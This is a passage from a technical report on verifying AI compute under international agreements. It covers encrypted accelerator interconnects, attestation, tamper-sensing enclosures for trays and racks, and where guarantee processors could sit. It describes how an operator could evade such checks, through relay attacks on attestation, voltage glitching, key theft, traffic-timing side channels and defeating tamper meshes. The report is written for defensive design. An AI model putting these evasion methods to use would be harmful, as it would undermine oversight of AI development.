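Nvidia has been moving towards encrypted scale-up links because its customers want to run valuable models in other companies' data centres without letting the operators read the models. Confidential computing addresses this by running the customer's work in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which attests to its configuration before the customer sends any data.

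In the Hopper generation, one protected virtual machine can use eight accelerators. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the hardware encrypts data travelling between the host processor and the accelerators but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. According to Nvidia's summary of the feature, attestation covers the four NVLink switches as well as the accelerators. A Hopper server used this way needs an enclosure around all eight accelerators and their switches, because anyone who can reach the wires between them can read the data.

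Blackwell accelerators can encrypt NVLink, again in groups of up to eight. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on Nvidia's developer forum, this is possible because the cryptography circuits run at or near the full speed of the link. Nvidia reports that models run at up to 98% of their normal speed with confidential computing on. That figure is a best case for running finished models, and training may load the links differently.

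Eight accelerators would fill only two compute trays of an NVL72. The Blackwell version of that rack also has Grace host processors, and Aubrey lists confidential computing as not available on Grace. Nvidia's guide to Grace Blackwell says the accelerators can protect NVLink when paired with a suitable host, so the obstacle seems to be the Grace host. Anyone who wants a guarantee to cover the many Blackwell racks already in use should probably plan to enclose the whole rack.

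Vera Rubin is supposed to remove this limit. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that, according to Nvidia, the new Vera host processor makes possible the first trusted execution environment that spans a rack. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every bus across 72 accelerators and 36 host processors, and the entire NVLink network. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same performance as without encryption. If this works as described, NVLink traffic can safely leave a sealed tray.

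Attestation at this scale is less settled. In a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on it at Nvidia, described the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, host processors and switches as one trusted system. The problems they named included relay attacks, substitution attacks and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. In a relay attack, the owner might install an altered tray in the rack and forward the inspector's questions to a genuine tray elsewhere. The answers would carry valid signatures but describe the wrong machine. To rule this out, the inspector needs proof that the tray answering is the one connected to the other 17.

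It is also unclear whether customers can use the rack-wide mode yet. The racks are shipping, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia Confidential Computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. But that name also covers the Hopper and Blackwell features, so the list doesn't show that any of them offers an encrypted Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia has previously released features later than the chips they run on. In the forum discussion about Blackwell, a user who had set up a confidential machine with eight accelerators found no sign of NVLink, and the reply was that encryption support would come in a later release. An agreement shouldn't depend on the rack-wide mode until a customer or an independent tester reports on it in use.

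Even a finished version would need changes for verification. The user turns confidential mode on, but an inspector needs to know that it was on for the whole period in question. The mode also disables the accelerator's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne list those counters among the measurements a guarantee processor might use to check a workload. They also point out that the current implementation blocks other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly, which a plug-in guarantee processor might need to do. Nvidia has a developer mode that keeps both encryption and the counters on, so the conflict over counters looks fixable.

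### Switches that add up data

A switch that only forwards encrypted messages can stay outside the boundary. It must read each message's destination but not its contents. The owner could make the switch drop or delay messages, but this would mainly slow down the owner's own job.

Some switches also do arithmetic. During training, each accelerator computes its own gradients, and all of them then need the total. Suppose 72 accelerators each have 1 GB of gradients. If the switches only forward data, each accelerator sends almost 2 GB using the usual method. If the switches add up the gradients, each accelerator sends 1 GB and gets back the 1 GB total. Nvidia calls its version SHARP.

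A switch that adds numbers must, in practice, be able to read them. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the best known methods for arithmetic on encrypted data are too slow for AI by many orders of magnitude. Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that such switches need their own guarantee processors and enclosures. The switch would decrypt incoming data inside its enclosure, add it up and encrypt the result before sending it on. Anyone who broke into that enclosure could read the gradients of every accelerator connected to the switch, or change the totals.

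For an NVL72 with a box around each tray, this means sealing nine switch trays as well as the 18 compute trays. The owner could avoid sealing the switches by turning off their arithmetic and accepting about twice as much traffic for each sum. This works only if the encryption runs all the way from one accelerator to another, because a switch that decrypts and re-encrypts messages has access to the data even if it does no arithmetic. Nvidia includes the switches in its attestation, which suggests that it expects users to trust them in any case.

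A box around the whole rack encloses the NVLink switches, so they can add up data freely. If the switches of the scale-out network add up gradients from several racks, they would need sealed boxes too. There is less reason to insist on in-switch addition there, though, because much less data crosses between racks.

### TPU pods

The optical switches in a TPU pod are easier to leave outside the enclosures, because they don't read the data they carry and would work just as well if it were encrypted. Authentication would also limit what the owner could do by changing the switches' settings. If the owner redirected a link to a chip missing from the membership record, the connection would fail because that chip would have no valid key.

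According to NAND Research, the TPU 8i also has an on-chip unit that combines data from many chips, so the adding would happen inside any enclosure that held the chip. A TPU pod therefore seems well suited to small enclosures, provided that the links between them are in fact encrypted.

Google hasn't clearly said that it encrypts the links between its TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that processes personal data from phones on TPUs. Its servers attest to one another and encrypt the messages between them, and the TPUs run on what Google calls a hardened platform. The document doesn't mention encryption of the inter-chip interconnect. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains that TPUs exchange activations and gradients directly, without passing them through the host processor or an ordinary network card, so encrypting messages between servers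 wouldn't protect the interconnect.

The newest relevant product is Google's TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026. Google Cloud describes it as optimised for "secure and confidential inference" and lists it as coming soon. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that it has AMD host processors instead of Google's usual Arm ones. The change makes sense for a confidential system, because Google's existing service already relies on AMD processors for the protected part of its work. But neither the new host processors nor the word "confidential" establishes whether the 8tx encrypts the links between its chips.

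If the links carry readable data, the rule requires one wall around all the chips that share them, which could mean enclosing up to 300 racks for a full superpod. The owner could instead unplug the links that leave each sealed rack and connect the racks only through the scale-out network. This would be much simpler to secure, but it would split a machine of 9,600 chips into 300 machines of 32 chips each, with slower connections between them.

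### Cerebras systems

Cerebras doesn't appear to have said whether it encrypts the links between its wafers. The amount of data is manageable, since each CS-4 wafer has 2.4 Tb/s of outside bandwidth, which three 800 Gb/s encrypting network cards could match. The reprogrammable chips in the backpack's network modules would be a convenient place to encrypt this traffic, since all of it already passes through them, but it isn't public whether they have room for the encryption logic.

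Delay could be more of a concern than volume. ServeTheHome reports that data can pass directly from one wafer to the next in as little as 2 microseconds. In a hypothetical model spread over 20 wafers, the activations would cross between wafers 19 times for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. If encryption added a microsecond to each crossing, a model that writes 1,000 tokens per second would take about 2% longer per token. Hardware that prepares its encryption stream in advance should add less delay.

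Standard encryption for Ethernet links normally works from one device to the next, so any switch between two wafers would decrypt the data. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* says the CS-4's network uses switches from Arista Networks. To keep these switches outside the boundary, Cerebras would have to encrypt from backpack to backpack, or the operator could avoid them by using the direct links.

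Training is harder to protect because MemoryX and SwarmX, like an adding switch, must read the data they process. Encrypting the cables is therefore not enough to support a claim about which model a Cerebras cluster trained. MemoryX and SwarmX would also need sealed enclosures, though their ordinary processors and memory should be easier to enclose than the wafer.

### What stays exposed

Encryption protects data only while it travels. An accelerator must decrypt its inputs before using them, so the chips, and often their memory, hold readable weights and activations along with the keys for the links. An owner who can open a compute tray without leaving a trace can target these instead of the encrypted cables. With a stolen key, an undeclared accelerator could pose as a legitimate one and join the job. In the key scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each accelerator also holds the keys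 of the accelerators that send it data, so the break-in would expose their messages too.

On Blackwell, as on Hopper, Nvidia designed confidential computing to resist only basic physical attacks, for which Nertney and Mandakolathur give the example of devices inserted on the PCIe or memory connections. In 2025, several research teams showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat confidential computing on widely used processors. So a tray with encrypted links still needs a tamper-evident enclosure. Encrypting the accelerator's memory as well, at the 9 to 11% estimated above, would protect the connections to the memory but not the chip that decrypts the data.

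Slow links also need protection. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets technicians work on the machine remotely. It can normally reach almost everything in the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential mode, Nvidia's accelerators give this controller only basic information about the card's health and also shut off a connection normally used for debugging. A sealed tray would need similar limits on its host processors, network cards and storage. Without them, the owner could use a slow management connection to get the keys that protect terabytes per second of NVLink traffic.

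An observer can also learn something from encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service didn't pad its messages to a standard length, so the encrypted versions revealed how long the originals were, and that the timing of requests was visible. In a training cluster, similar patterns might help a rival estimate the size of a model's layers. The owner might also use the timing of messages to signal to equipment outside the boundary, though probably far too slowly for hidden accelerators to do a useful share of the training. Sending messages of equal length at regular intervals would hide these patterns but use some of the link's capacity for padding.

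## Tamper sensing, cooling and power at tray and rack size

Tamper-responsive enclosures already work well around security modules, the cards and small boxes that guard cryptographic keys. An NVL72 rack is much harder to enclose because it turns about 120 kW of electricity into heat, and the enclosure needs openings for coolant, power and roughly 150 cables. Sensors like those around a card could in principle protect a tray or a rack, but they would have to cover a far larger surface without raising an alarm when a fan starts or the coolant warms up.

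### What works around a security module

The US standard FIPS 140 has four security levels. Devices at level 3 and above should detect physical attacks and respond by erasing their secrets, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021). In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at level 4, all from IBM or Private Machines.

IBM's older 4765 module is a good example of the design. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al.) describes how the whole module is wrapped in a flexible plastic envelope that has four layers of conductive tracks and a coat of hard resin. The tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart. The module stores its keys only in memory that loses its contents without power. A circuit inside the envelope continuously measures the tracks' resistance and erases the keys if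 a drill cuts through.

The width of the tracks determines the smallest drill that the mesh is certain to detect. If the tracks on one layer cover the gaps in the next, a drill twice as wide as a track must cut one. If gaps remain, the drill must be three times as wide as a track. HP's Atalla module also reached level 4, with tracks and gaps 1 mm wide, so the top rating doesn't require a very fine mesh. The only apparent difference between its level 3 and level 4 versions was that the level 4 version also erased its keys when the temperature left a set range.

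The battery causes much of the practical trouble. The monitoring circuit has to run from the day the factory switches it on, even in transit, where cold or vibration can set off a false alarm. Immler and colleagues say suppliers therefore typically ship such modules by priority service, in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs flat, the keys are lost. HP's module used ten batteries. IBM's module was rated to operate only between 10 and 35 °C, and the inside of a sealed tray that gives off nearly 7 kW would probably get hotter than that.

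### Covers that produce their own key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery because it works as a physical unclonable function (PUF). It is a flexible circuit board about a quarter of a millimetre thick, and the sensing area of the test version measured 14 × 14 cm. Sixteen electrodes on one layer cross 16 on another, forming 256 small sensors. Each sensor has a slightly different capacitance (its ability to store charge) because no two tracks are manufactured exactly alike. The circuit compares neighbouring sensors in pairs to cancel out shared effects such as temperature, leaving 128 values.

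At the factory, the device computes a key from these values, uses it to encrypt its sensitive data and then discards the key. At each startup, it checks for cut or shorted tracks, measures the capacitances again, corrects small errors and recomputes the key. The sensors then monitor for intrusion while the device runs. Capacitance is also harder to fake than resistance. An attacker can measure a resistive track while the power is off and bridge it with a matching resistor, but the capacitances of these sensors differ by only a few femtofarads, and a probe can disturb the measurement by more than that.

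The researchers made 115 covers and drilled through several of them. A 0.3 mm hole always cut at least one electrode on each layer and changed at least 23 of the 128 values, so the device could not have recovered its key. Repairing the electrodes left fewer values wrong. After the team drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the electrodes with fine copper wire, 18 values were wrong, and after a repaired 0.3 mm hole in a carefully chosen spot, only eight were. The team estimated about 3.5 bits of uncertainty per value, so an attacker who could read the other 120 values would need a few hundred million guesses to find the key, which is easy for a computer. A separate check of the uncorrected capacitances still revealed the damage. The repairs were also easier than they would be in practice, because the team did part of the work on the 5 mm hole from the inside before mounting the cover.

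Between −20 and 60 °C, the cover's values drifted by only about a quarter of what the design tolerates, and typically no more than five were wrong. The device corrects those errors automatically, but *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* points out that the same correction can also undo the effects of drilling. A larger or noisier enclosure would need more correction, so holes would be harder to detect. Immler and colleagues were aiming for security comparable to FIPS 140 level 3, the second-highest level.

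The length of track needed is a problem for a tray or a rack. Tracks 0.1 mm wide with 0.1 mm gaps, as in this cover, add up to 5 km per square metre on each layer. One layer around a rack with 8.8 m² of surface would have 44 km of track, and a break anywhere would look like an intrusion. HP's 1 mm pattern would need a tenth as much. The coarser mesh may be good enough at this size, because replacing a part or attaching a probe deep inside a rack probably takes a bigger hole than reaching a chip a few millimetres below a cover.

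Corners and doors are also weak points. Immler and colleagues traced some abnormal readings to small cracks where they had bent the cover's flaps, and the flaps also aged worst in heat and humidity. Their material is meant to be bent only once, so a mesh on a rack door would need a more flexible material at the hinge, or a separate panel with contacts that open when the door does. Fixed panels would have to overlap at the joints so that no blade could slip between them.

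### Radio sensing inside a server

Radio can monitor a large enclosure without a mesh. Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits at frequencies from 2 to 9 GHz, and the other measures how much of the signal arrives at each frequency. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so the pattern depends on how its contents are arranged. The system compares each new measurement with one recorded when the case was known to be intact, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set threshold.

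In an empty aluminium box measuring 60 × 31 × 11 cm, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. The team then tested the system for ten days in a working server measuring 45 × 76 × 9 cm, while the server's processors alternated between idle and full load. A robot repeatedly lowered a 1 mm needle 40 mm through holes in the lid. With the threshold set to give no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

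These figures leave out part of the server. The needle fitted through 170 holes, but the researchers excluded most of the other 53 because metal parts shielded those areas from the antennas. More antennas might cover those areas. The method also works poorly within about a quarter of a wavelength of any wall (roughly 1 to 3.5 cm at these frequencies), which is a bigger limitation for trays because a compute tray is only about 4.5 cm high. At the longest wavelengths, the tray's whole interior is too close to the lid or the floor, and at the shortest, only the middle 3 cm is well covered.

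Moving parts, such as fans, also make tampering harder to detect. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a working desktop computer, 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm, with a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions. With a band 7 GHz wide, they detected every insertion. Transmitting over so much of the radio spectrum may break regulations, so they also tried a band of only 20 MHz. With the fan off and no false alarms, this version missed 24% of insertions. With the fan on, 83% of measurements of the untouched computer set off the alarm. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system missed 77% of insertions.

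The team largely solved this with a panel of 64 small, electronically switchable reflectors. After they tuned the panel with the fan running, the system missed 23% of insertions and raised no false alarms. The panel also makes the system harder to fool. An attacker who knows how a needle will change the signal could transmit a second signal to cancel the change, but can't work out the right signal in advance if the reflectors keep switching at random.

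A thin needle is a demanding test because it changes the fingerprint far less than the open lid or large hole needed to remove a guarantee processor. Missing a quarter of needle insertions is therefore less worrying for removal than for an attack that only needs to touch a wire and read a key.

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) spent four weeks monitoring a steel container much bigger than a rack (6 × 2.2 × 2.1 m), with empty steel drums inside. They wanted a way to confirm from abroad that nuclear warheads stay in storage. The inspector first visits the container, sets 20 motorised mirrors to many random combinations of angles and secretly records the radio fingerprint for each. Later she sends the owner one of those combinations, and the owner has to reply with the matching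 fingerprint within a short time. If anything in the container has changed, the owner can't produce it. The system detected a drum that had moved by about 1 mm.

This method doesn't rely on secret keys or trusted sensors at the site, which suits rival states. Its security depends on the owner being unable to predict the fingerprints. The researchers estimated that a neural network would need about 11 million recorded examples to predict them, which would take eight weeks of continuous measurement to collect. Adding mirrors would raise that number. The researchers mention data centres as a possible use.

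Size alone therefore does not prevent radio sensing from protecting a rack. But the drums stood still, while a GB200 rack contains fans, and a hose that shifts by a millimetre as water pressure changes might affect the signal in the same way as an intruder. The metal trays would also block radio waves from entering them, so antennas in the rack would mainly monitor the space between the outer wall and the trays, which an intruder has to cross to reach anything. Vera Rubin's fully liquid-cooled trays should be easier to monitor from inside than trays with fans.

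### How much wall each accelerator needs

The calculation below compares a wall around each compute tray with one around the whole rack. It assumes a tray of 45 × 76 × 4.5 cm, which is as wide and deep as the server in Staat and colleagues' test but half as high, and a rack 0.6 m wide, 1.1 m deep and 2.2 m high. Real enclosures would need some extra room for sensors.

| | Wall around a compute tray | Wall around a rack |
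|---|---|---|
| Surface of one enclosure | 0.8 m² | 8.8 m² |
| Accelerators inside | 4 | 72 |
| Surface per accelerator | 0.20 m² | 0.12 m² |
| Surface per accelerator, including nine sealed switch trays | 0.30 m² | 0.12 m² |

Enclosing the whole rack takes 8.8 m² of wall, compared with about 21 m² for enclosing its 27 trays separately. This saves material, but each hole exposes more accelerators. If manufacturing flaws are equally common in every square metre of wall, the expected number of accelerators behind a flawed wall is about 11 times as high for the rack as for the 18 compute trays. The same ratio applies to the number of accelerators affected by false alarms, because the rack would have fewer false alarms but each would affect 18 times as many accelerators.

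A rack-sized enclosure has more room for sensors and batteries and needs fewer openings. These are therefore better arguments for it than the saving in surface, which is a weak one. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining a chip-sized enclosure with a larger one, so that an attacker who gets through the outer wall still has to bring delicate tools to the inner one. The same reasoning supports putting a simple seal on each tray inside a protected rack.

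### Coolant

Cooling water can enter the enclosure through pipes or stay outside and absorb heat at the wall. If all 120 kW of the rack's heat goes into water that warms by 10 °C, the rack needs about 170 litres per minute. At a flow speed of 2 metres per second, the supply and return pipes must each have an inner diameter of a little over 4 cm. A compute tray needs only about 10 litres per minute and pipes about 1 cm wide, but the 18 trays together need 36 pipe openings.

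The coolant stays in a sealed channel all the way to the metal plates on the chips and back, so a pipe through the wall doesn't open directly onto the electronics. An attacker would have to stop the flow, push a tool up the pipe and cut through it from the inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a barrier in the opening that lets liquid through but blocks tools. The barrier would have to be coarse enough not to clog, and staff would need a way to clean it from outside.

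In a closed loop, like the one in Cerebras's CS-3, the coolant never leaves the enclosure. It transfers its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates that keeps the two liquids apart. This leaves no direct passage for a tool, and because the amount of coolant is fixed, a fall in pressure could reveal a puncture, though it could also mean an ordinary leak. The coolant would run a few degrees warmer than the building's water, and the pump would have to sit inside the sealed space, where staff couldn't easily replace it.

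For a rack, the closed loop looks better if the pumps are reliable, because the rack needs only one exchanger and can hold a spare pump. A tray has little room for either, so the pipes would probably have to pass through its wall. Leaks matter in both cases. Nvidia fits leak detectors in the GB200 rack, and a sealed enclosure would need to send their warnings out while staying closed.

### Air

Air needs a much larger opening than water. Suppose that 15% of the rack's heat, or 18 kW, leaves in air that warms by 15 °C. The fans would have to move about a cubic metre of air every second. At 2 metres per second, the inlet would take up half a square metre, more than a third of the front of the rack, and the outlet would need the same area.

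Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could record the foam's exact shape and detect any damage to it. Nobody appears to have tested this at the airflow a rack needs, and the foam would resist the flow and collect dust. A simpler solution is to keep the air inside, blow it over a water-cooled radiator and send all the heat out through the coolant. The wall could then be solid, although the fans would still disturb a radio sensor.

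### Power and cables

The bus bar, the metal bar that distributes power in the GB200 rack, carries roughly 2,400 amperes. If the wall encloses the bar but not the power shelves, the bar has to cross the wall. That crossing is easy to protect because a solid bar has no space inside it for a tool, and the mesh can run right up to its insulation. If the wall also encloses the shelves, only ordinary supply cables cross it. But this puts 48 air-cooled power supplies inside, six in each of eight shelves, so the enclosure would have to deal with warm air even if every tray were fully liquid-cooled.

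An attacker can tamper with a chip through its power supply without making a hole in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which the attacker briefly disturbs the supply just as the chip checks its firmware's signature. The check can wrongly succeed and let the chip run altered firmware. The converters between the bus bar and the chips should smooth out most disturbances from outside, but the enclosure would still need filters and voltage sensors where the power comes in.

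The rack's data cables could end at a fixed metal panel in the wall, with connectors on both sides. Staff could then replace the outer cable without disturbing the wall or moving anything inside. Optical fibres need the same kind of panel, though their openings can be smaller.

Trays are harder to seal because the back of each compute tray has to connect to NVLink, the bus bar and the coolant manifolds when a technician pushes the tray into the rack. A sealed tray's wall would therefore be most interrupted at its most important connections. The maker could put a metal shell with its own mesh around the inside of each connector, but the shell would have to fit into a few centimetres of height.

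Every opening also leaves an edge where the mesh stops, and radio sensing is weakest there, close to the wall. One solution is to line each opening with a tube of mesh that extends several centimetres inwards. A tool would then have to cut the tube or continue to its end, where radio sensing can detect it more easily. A rack should have enough space for this, but a tray may not.

### Batteries and false alarms

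Radio sensing, like a resistive mesh, has to keep working when the main power is off. Staat and colleagues say that the device must treat even a brief loss of power to the monitor as a possible break-in, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. If the radios and monitoring circuits around a rack used 1 watt, they would need 720 watt-hours for 30 days in transit and storage. That is about as much as ten laptop batteries hold, and a rack has room for them. Sealing 18 trays separately could take 18 times as much energy if each tray's monitoring also used 1 watt, though smaller enclosures might need less.

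A PUF mesh needs no battery but can't detect an attack while the power is off. It reveals the damage at the next start-up, which is soon enough for an agreement that needs only tamper evidence. The owner could also install and seal the rack on site with inspectors present, so the sensors wouldn't have to survive shipping. The inspectors would then need another way to check that nobody altered the hardware before it arrived.

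The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If it erases keys or destroys accelerators, one false alarm could put a whole rack out of service. If the aim is only to catch secret cheating, the enclosure can record the alarm in a signed log for an inspector to investigate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a message that all is well, so that inspectors can follow up when the messages stop. Follow-up by inspectors makes occasional false alarms tolerable, but not frequent ones, because an owner could set off many on purpose to hide a real intrusion among them.

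### Cabinets and containers of similar size

Existing products and prototypes offer parts of a rack design, but their ratings are for other problems. Staat and colleagues report that Amazon's key management appliance has a level 3 physical security rating that covers its whole chassis. The case is hard metal, and a switch triggers key erasure if someone removes the cover. A switch is cheap and would work just as well on a rack door, but an attacker could avoid it by cutting through a panel.

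The US government approves steel cabinets for classified network equipment, rated by how long they should resist an intruder. This delay is useful where guards will arrive in time, but less useful when the intruder owns the building and can work undisturbed for weeks. The shielded racks in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which must meet the US specification NSA 94-106, are meant to block leaks. Their shielding could also help with radio sensing, which works best in a closed metal space with little outside interference.

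Nuclear inspectors face the most similar opponent, a state that controls the site and may want to cheat in secret. They rely on seals and cameras, which Petrie and Aarne think would be fairly simple to adapt for accelerators, since data centres usually have cameras already. These methods are probably the quickest way to protect a whole rack against such cheating.

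## Where the guarantee processor sits

A guarantee processor for an NVL72 rack could sit in at least six places: on the accelerator's die (the silicon that does the arithmetic), in a tray's management module, in the tray's network hardware, in a switch tray, in a controller for the rack, or in a controller for a group of racks. A processor close to the accelerators can measure their work directly. One farther away covers more of the machine but relies on reports from other components, which an attacker may be able to fake.

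The processor's position also affects what it can block. Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a guarantee processor that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. An interlock can stop a forbidden transfer because the accelerator has no other route. But it has to keep up with the traffic, and if it fails, the accelerator is cut off. A processor beside the data path can be much slower, and its failure may leave only a gap in the record.

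### On the accelerator die

A processor on the die could monitor everything the accelerator does, including NVLink traffic. Nvidia's chips already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, according to Petrie and Aarne. Some of these cores power the GPU System Processor, which has access to the whole chip, including its memory controllers.

The same processor starts the chip's security checks. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the processor's unchangeable start-up code loads and authenticates the firmware. The chip then combines a secret number fused into it with measurements of that firmware to derive the key that signs its attestations. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different key, for which Nvidia has issued no certificate.

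Signing claims requires more protection than blocking unapproved firmware. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that a device that only blocks unapproved firmware holds no secrets and just has to stop anyone from overwriting the maker's public key. A device that signs claims must also keep its private key secret.

Keeping a log on the die takes little bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels (small programs) per second and that each takes 1 KB to describe, or 10 KB per second in total. That estimate looks low for jobs made of many short kernels, but even 100 times that rate would be only 1 MB per second.

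Rechecking the arithmetic is far more demanding. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 compute units. A Vera Rubin accelerator has 224 units, so by the same standard the processor would need about 156 trillion 4-bit operations per second, much more than a small auditable core can manage. They accept that less processing power could work, and a slower processor could recheck a smaller sample.

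One drawback is trust, because rival states can't fully inspect Nvidia's proprietary cores. The other is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a purpose-built guarantee processor would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work.

### In the management module

The management module is probably the easiest part to replace. Each compute tray and switch tray in a GB200 rack has its own baseboard management controller. Petrie and Aarne say that the NVL72 mostly follows a standard that puts this controller on a plug-in module, so an operator can swap it without replacing the motherboard. The module already receives power readings and might be able to read the accelerators' memory.

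The guarantee processor can normally switch off a whole tray, but it can't block an individual transfer because it isn't on the main data path. Being off that path also makes its readings easier to fake. For example, someone who gets inside the tray could alter a power sensor, and the processor would record the wrong number.

The module is better suited to collecting evidence that other components have signed. Nvidia's guide to device attestation lists five components in a GB200 switch tray that have separate roots of trust: the management controller, a reprogrammable chip, the host processor and the two switch chips. The management controller collects their signed measurements and passes them to the inspector's software. An attacker who took over the controller could withhold the other components' reports but not forge them, because each component signs with its own key.

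### In the network card or data processing unit

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising position for developers outside the chip companies, because it can be replaced and is on the path to the scale-out network. In a Vera Rubin rack, the card would have to handle 1.6 Tb/s per accelerator, though the guarantee processor could read only a sample of the data from a buffer.

In an NVL72, NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network cards, so all 72 accelerators could train a model together without sending any gradients through them. A guarantee processor in a network card therefore suits a boundary around the whole rack, where the cards handle the traffic that crosses it. If the boundary were around each tray, the processor would miss most of the data that leaves the tray.

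The card can partly make up for this by reading the accelerator's memory, but not quickly. The PCIe connection on a Vera Rubin accelerator carries 128 GB/s in each direction, so copying all 288 GB of memory would take more than two seconds. The accelerator can go through its whole memory in about 13 milliseconds, so a full copy would mix data from many moments unless the job paused. The card would do better to check small samples.

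Vera Rubin trays also have a data processing unit, a network device with its own general-purpose processor for running infrastructure software. Nvidia's model is the 64-core BlueField-4. A feature called Astra connects it directly to each of the tray's network cards. Nvidia says this gives the unit control of all network traffic to and from the compute node for the first time. The unit programs rules into the cards, which enforce them, and software on the tray's main processors can't change those rules. Aubrey describes the result as a trust domain within the compute tray.

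This looks a lot like a guarantee processor, but Astra protects the cloud provider from its customers. The provider sets the rules through a separate management port. Under an international agreement, the provider itself may want to cheat, so the BlueField would have to reject new rules unless the parties to the agreement approve them.

Astra also controls more traffic than it can inspect. The systems integrator WWT explains in *Data protection becomes the foremost strategic priority* that training traffic on InfiniBand, a common type of scale-out network, goes through the separate network cards, not the BlueField. Nvidia doesn't mention NVLink in its description of Astra. Inspectors would have to check that a given machine has Astra, since Nvidia promises it only for "select" Rubin platforms in the BlueField-4 datasheet.

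### In a switch tray

NVLink traffic passes through the nine switch trays. If it is spread evenly, each tray carries one ninth of it, so a complete record needs a guarantee processor in every tray. To read all the traffic on Vera Rubin, each tray's processor would have to keep up with 28.8 TB/s. If the accelerators encrypt the traffic end to end, the processors can record only where messages go and how large they are.

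A slower processor could still monitor the software that controls the switches. In a GB200 rack this software runs on one switch tray, usually the first. Nvidia's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* describes the software's map of the network, which lists every accelerator, switch and port, and the device at the other end of each link. The map also covers the extra ports that some switch trays have for joining two racks, so it could help an inspector look for undeclared NVLink cables to a neighbouring rack.

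The control software can also block connections by dividing the accelerators into partitions. According to Nvidia's switch manual, accelerators in different partitions have no communication path between them. If the operator turns off the default partition, no NVLink traffic flows until someone creates a partition. A guarantee processor that had to approve each partition could limit a job to, say, 36 accelerators without handling any of the job's data.

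But the owner's administrators can currently log in to the switch and change the partitions, and the software's connection to an outside manager can run unencrypted. The map is therefore only as trustworthy as the switch tray that produces it. The compute trays provide a partial check, because each accelerator also reports its partition.

### In a rack or pod controller

The natural place for a rack controller is beside the two management switches, which already connect to the management controllers of all 27 trays. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, the logs from 72 accelerators would total only 720 KB per second. A rack controller would depend on the trays for almost all its information, unless it also inspected the 115 Tb/s of scale-out traffic. It could block a job by withholding encryption keys or partition approval.

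Some claims need records from many racks. One of Petrie and Aarne's examples uses a limit of 10²⁶ operations. At the 8-bit rate used in the encryption estimates above, a Vera Rubin rack at full speed would take about two and a half years to reach that limit. Nvidia's DGX SuperPOD, a group of eight racks with 576 accelerators, would take nearly four months.

Nvidia's Mission Control software already manages several racks together. For one family of GB300 racks, Nvidia specifies ten servers to run it. Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* says the software places jobs based on each accelerator's position in the NVLink network. A guarantee processor at this level could compare the job schedule with the racks' signed records. It should not hold keys that can sign for a rack, because an attacker who took over the processor could use them to forge records for the whole pod.

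The table below compares the positions for Vera Rubin. The last column assumes an attacker compromises one processor, but a flaw in shared software could expose every processor of the same kind.

| Position | What it can observe | What it can block | Speed needed | Accelerators exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Instructions, memory and all links | Any operation | About 10 KB/s for logs, much more for rechecking | 1 |
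| Management module | Power, firmware and signed reports | The whole tray | Low | 4 |
| Network card | Scale-out traffic and samples of memory | Scale-out transfers | 1.6 Tb/s | 1 |
| Data processing unit | Network settings and the traffic it carries itself | All of the tray's network traffic, but apparently not NVLink | Up to 0.8 Tb/s | 4 |
| Switch tray running the control software | Map of the NVLink network | Connections between accelerators | Low for control, 28.8 TB/s to read the tray's traffic | 72 |
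| Rack controller | Reports from 27 trays | Keys and partitions | Under 1 MB/s for logs | 72 |
| Pod controller (eight racks) | Rack records and job schedule | The start of a job | About 6 MB/s for logs | 576 |

### Equivalent positions in Cerebras systems and TPU pods

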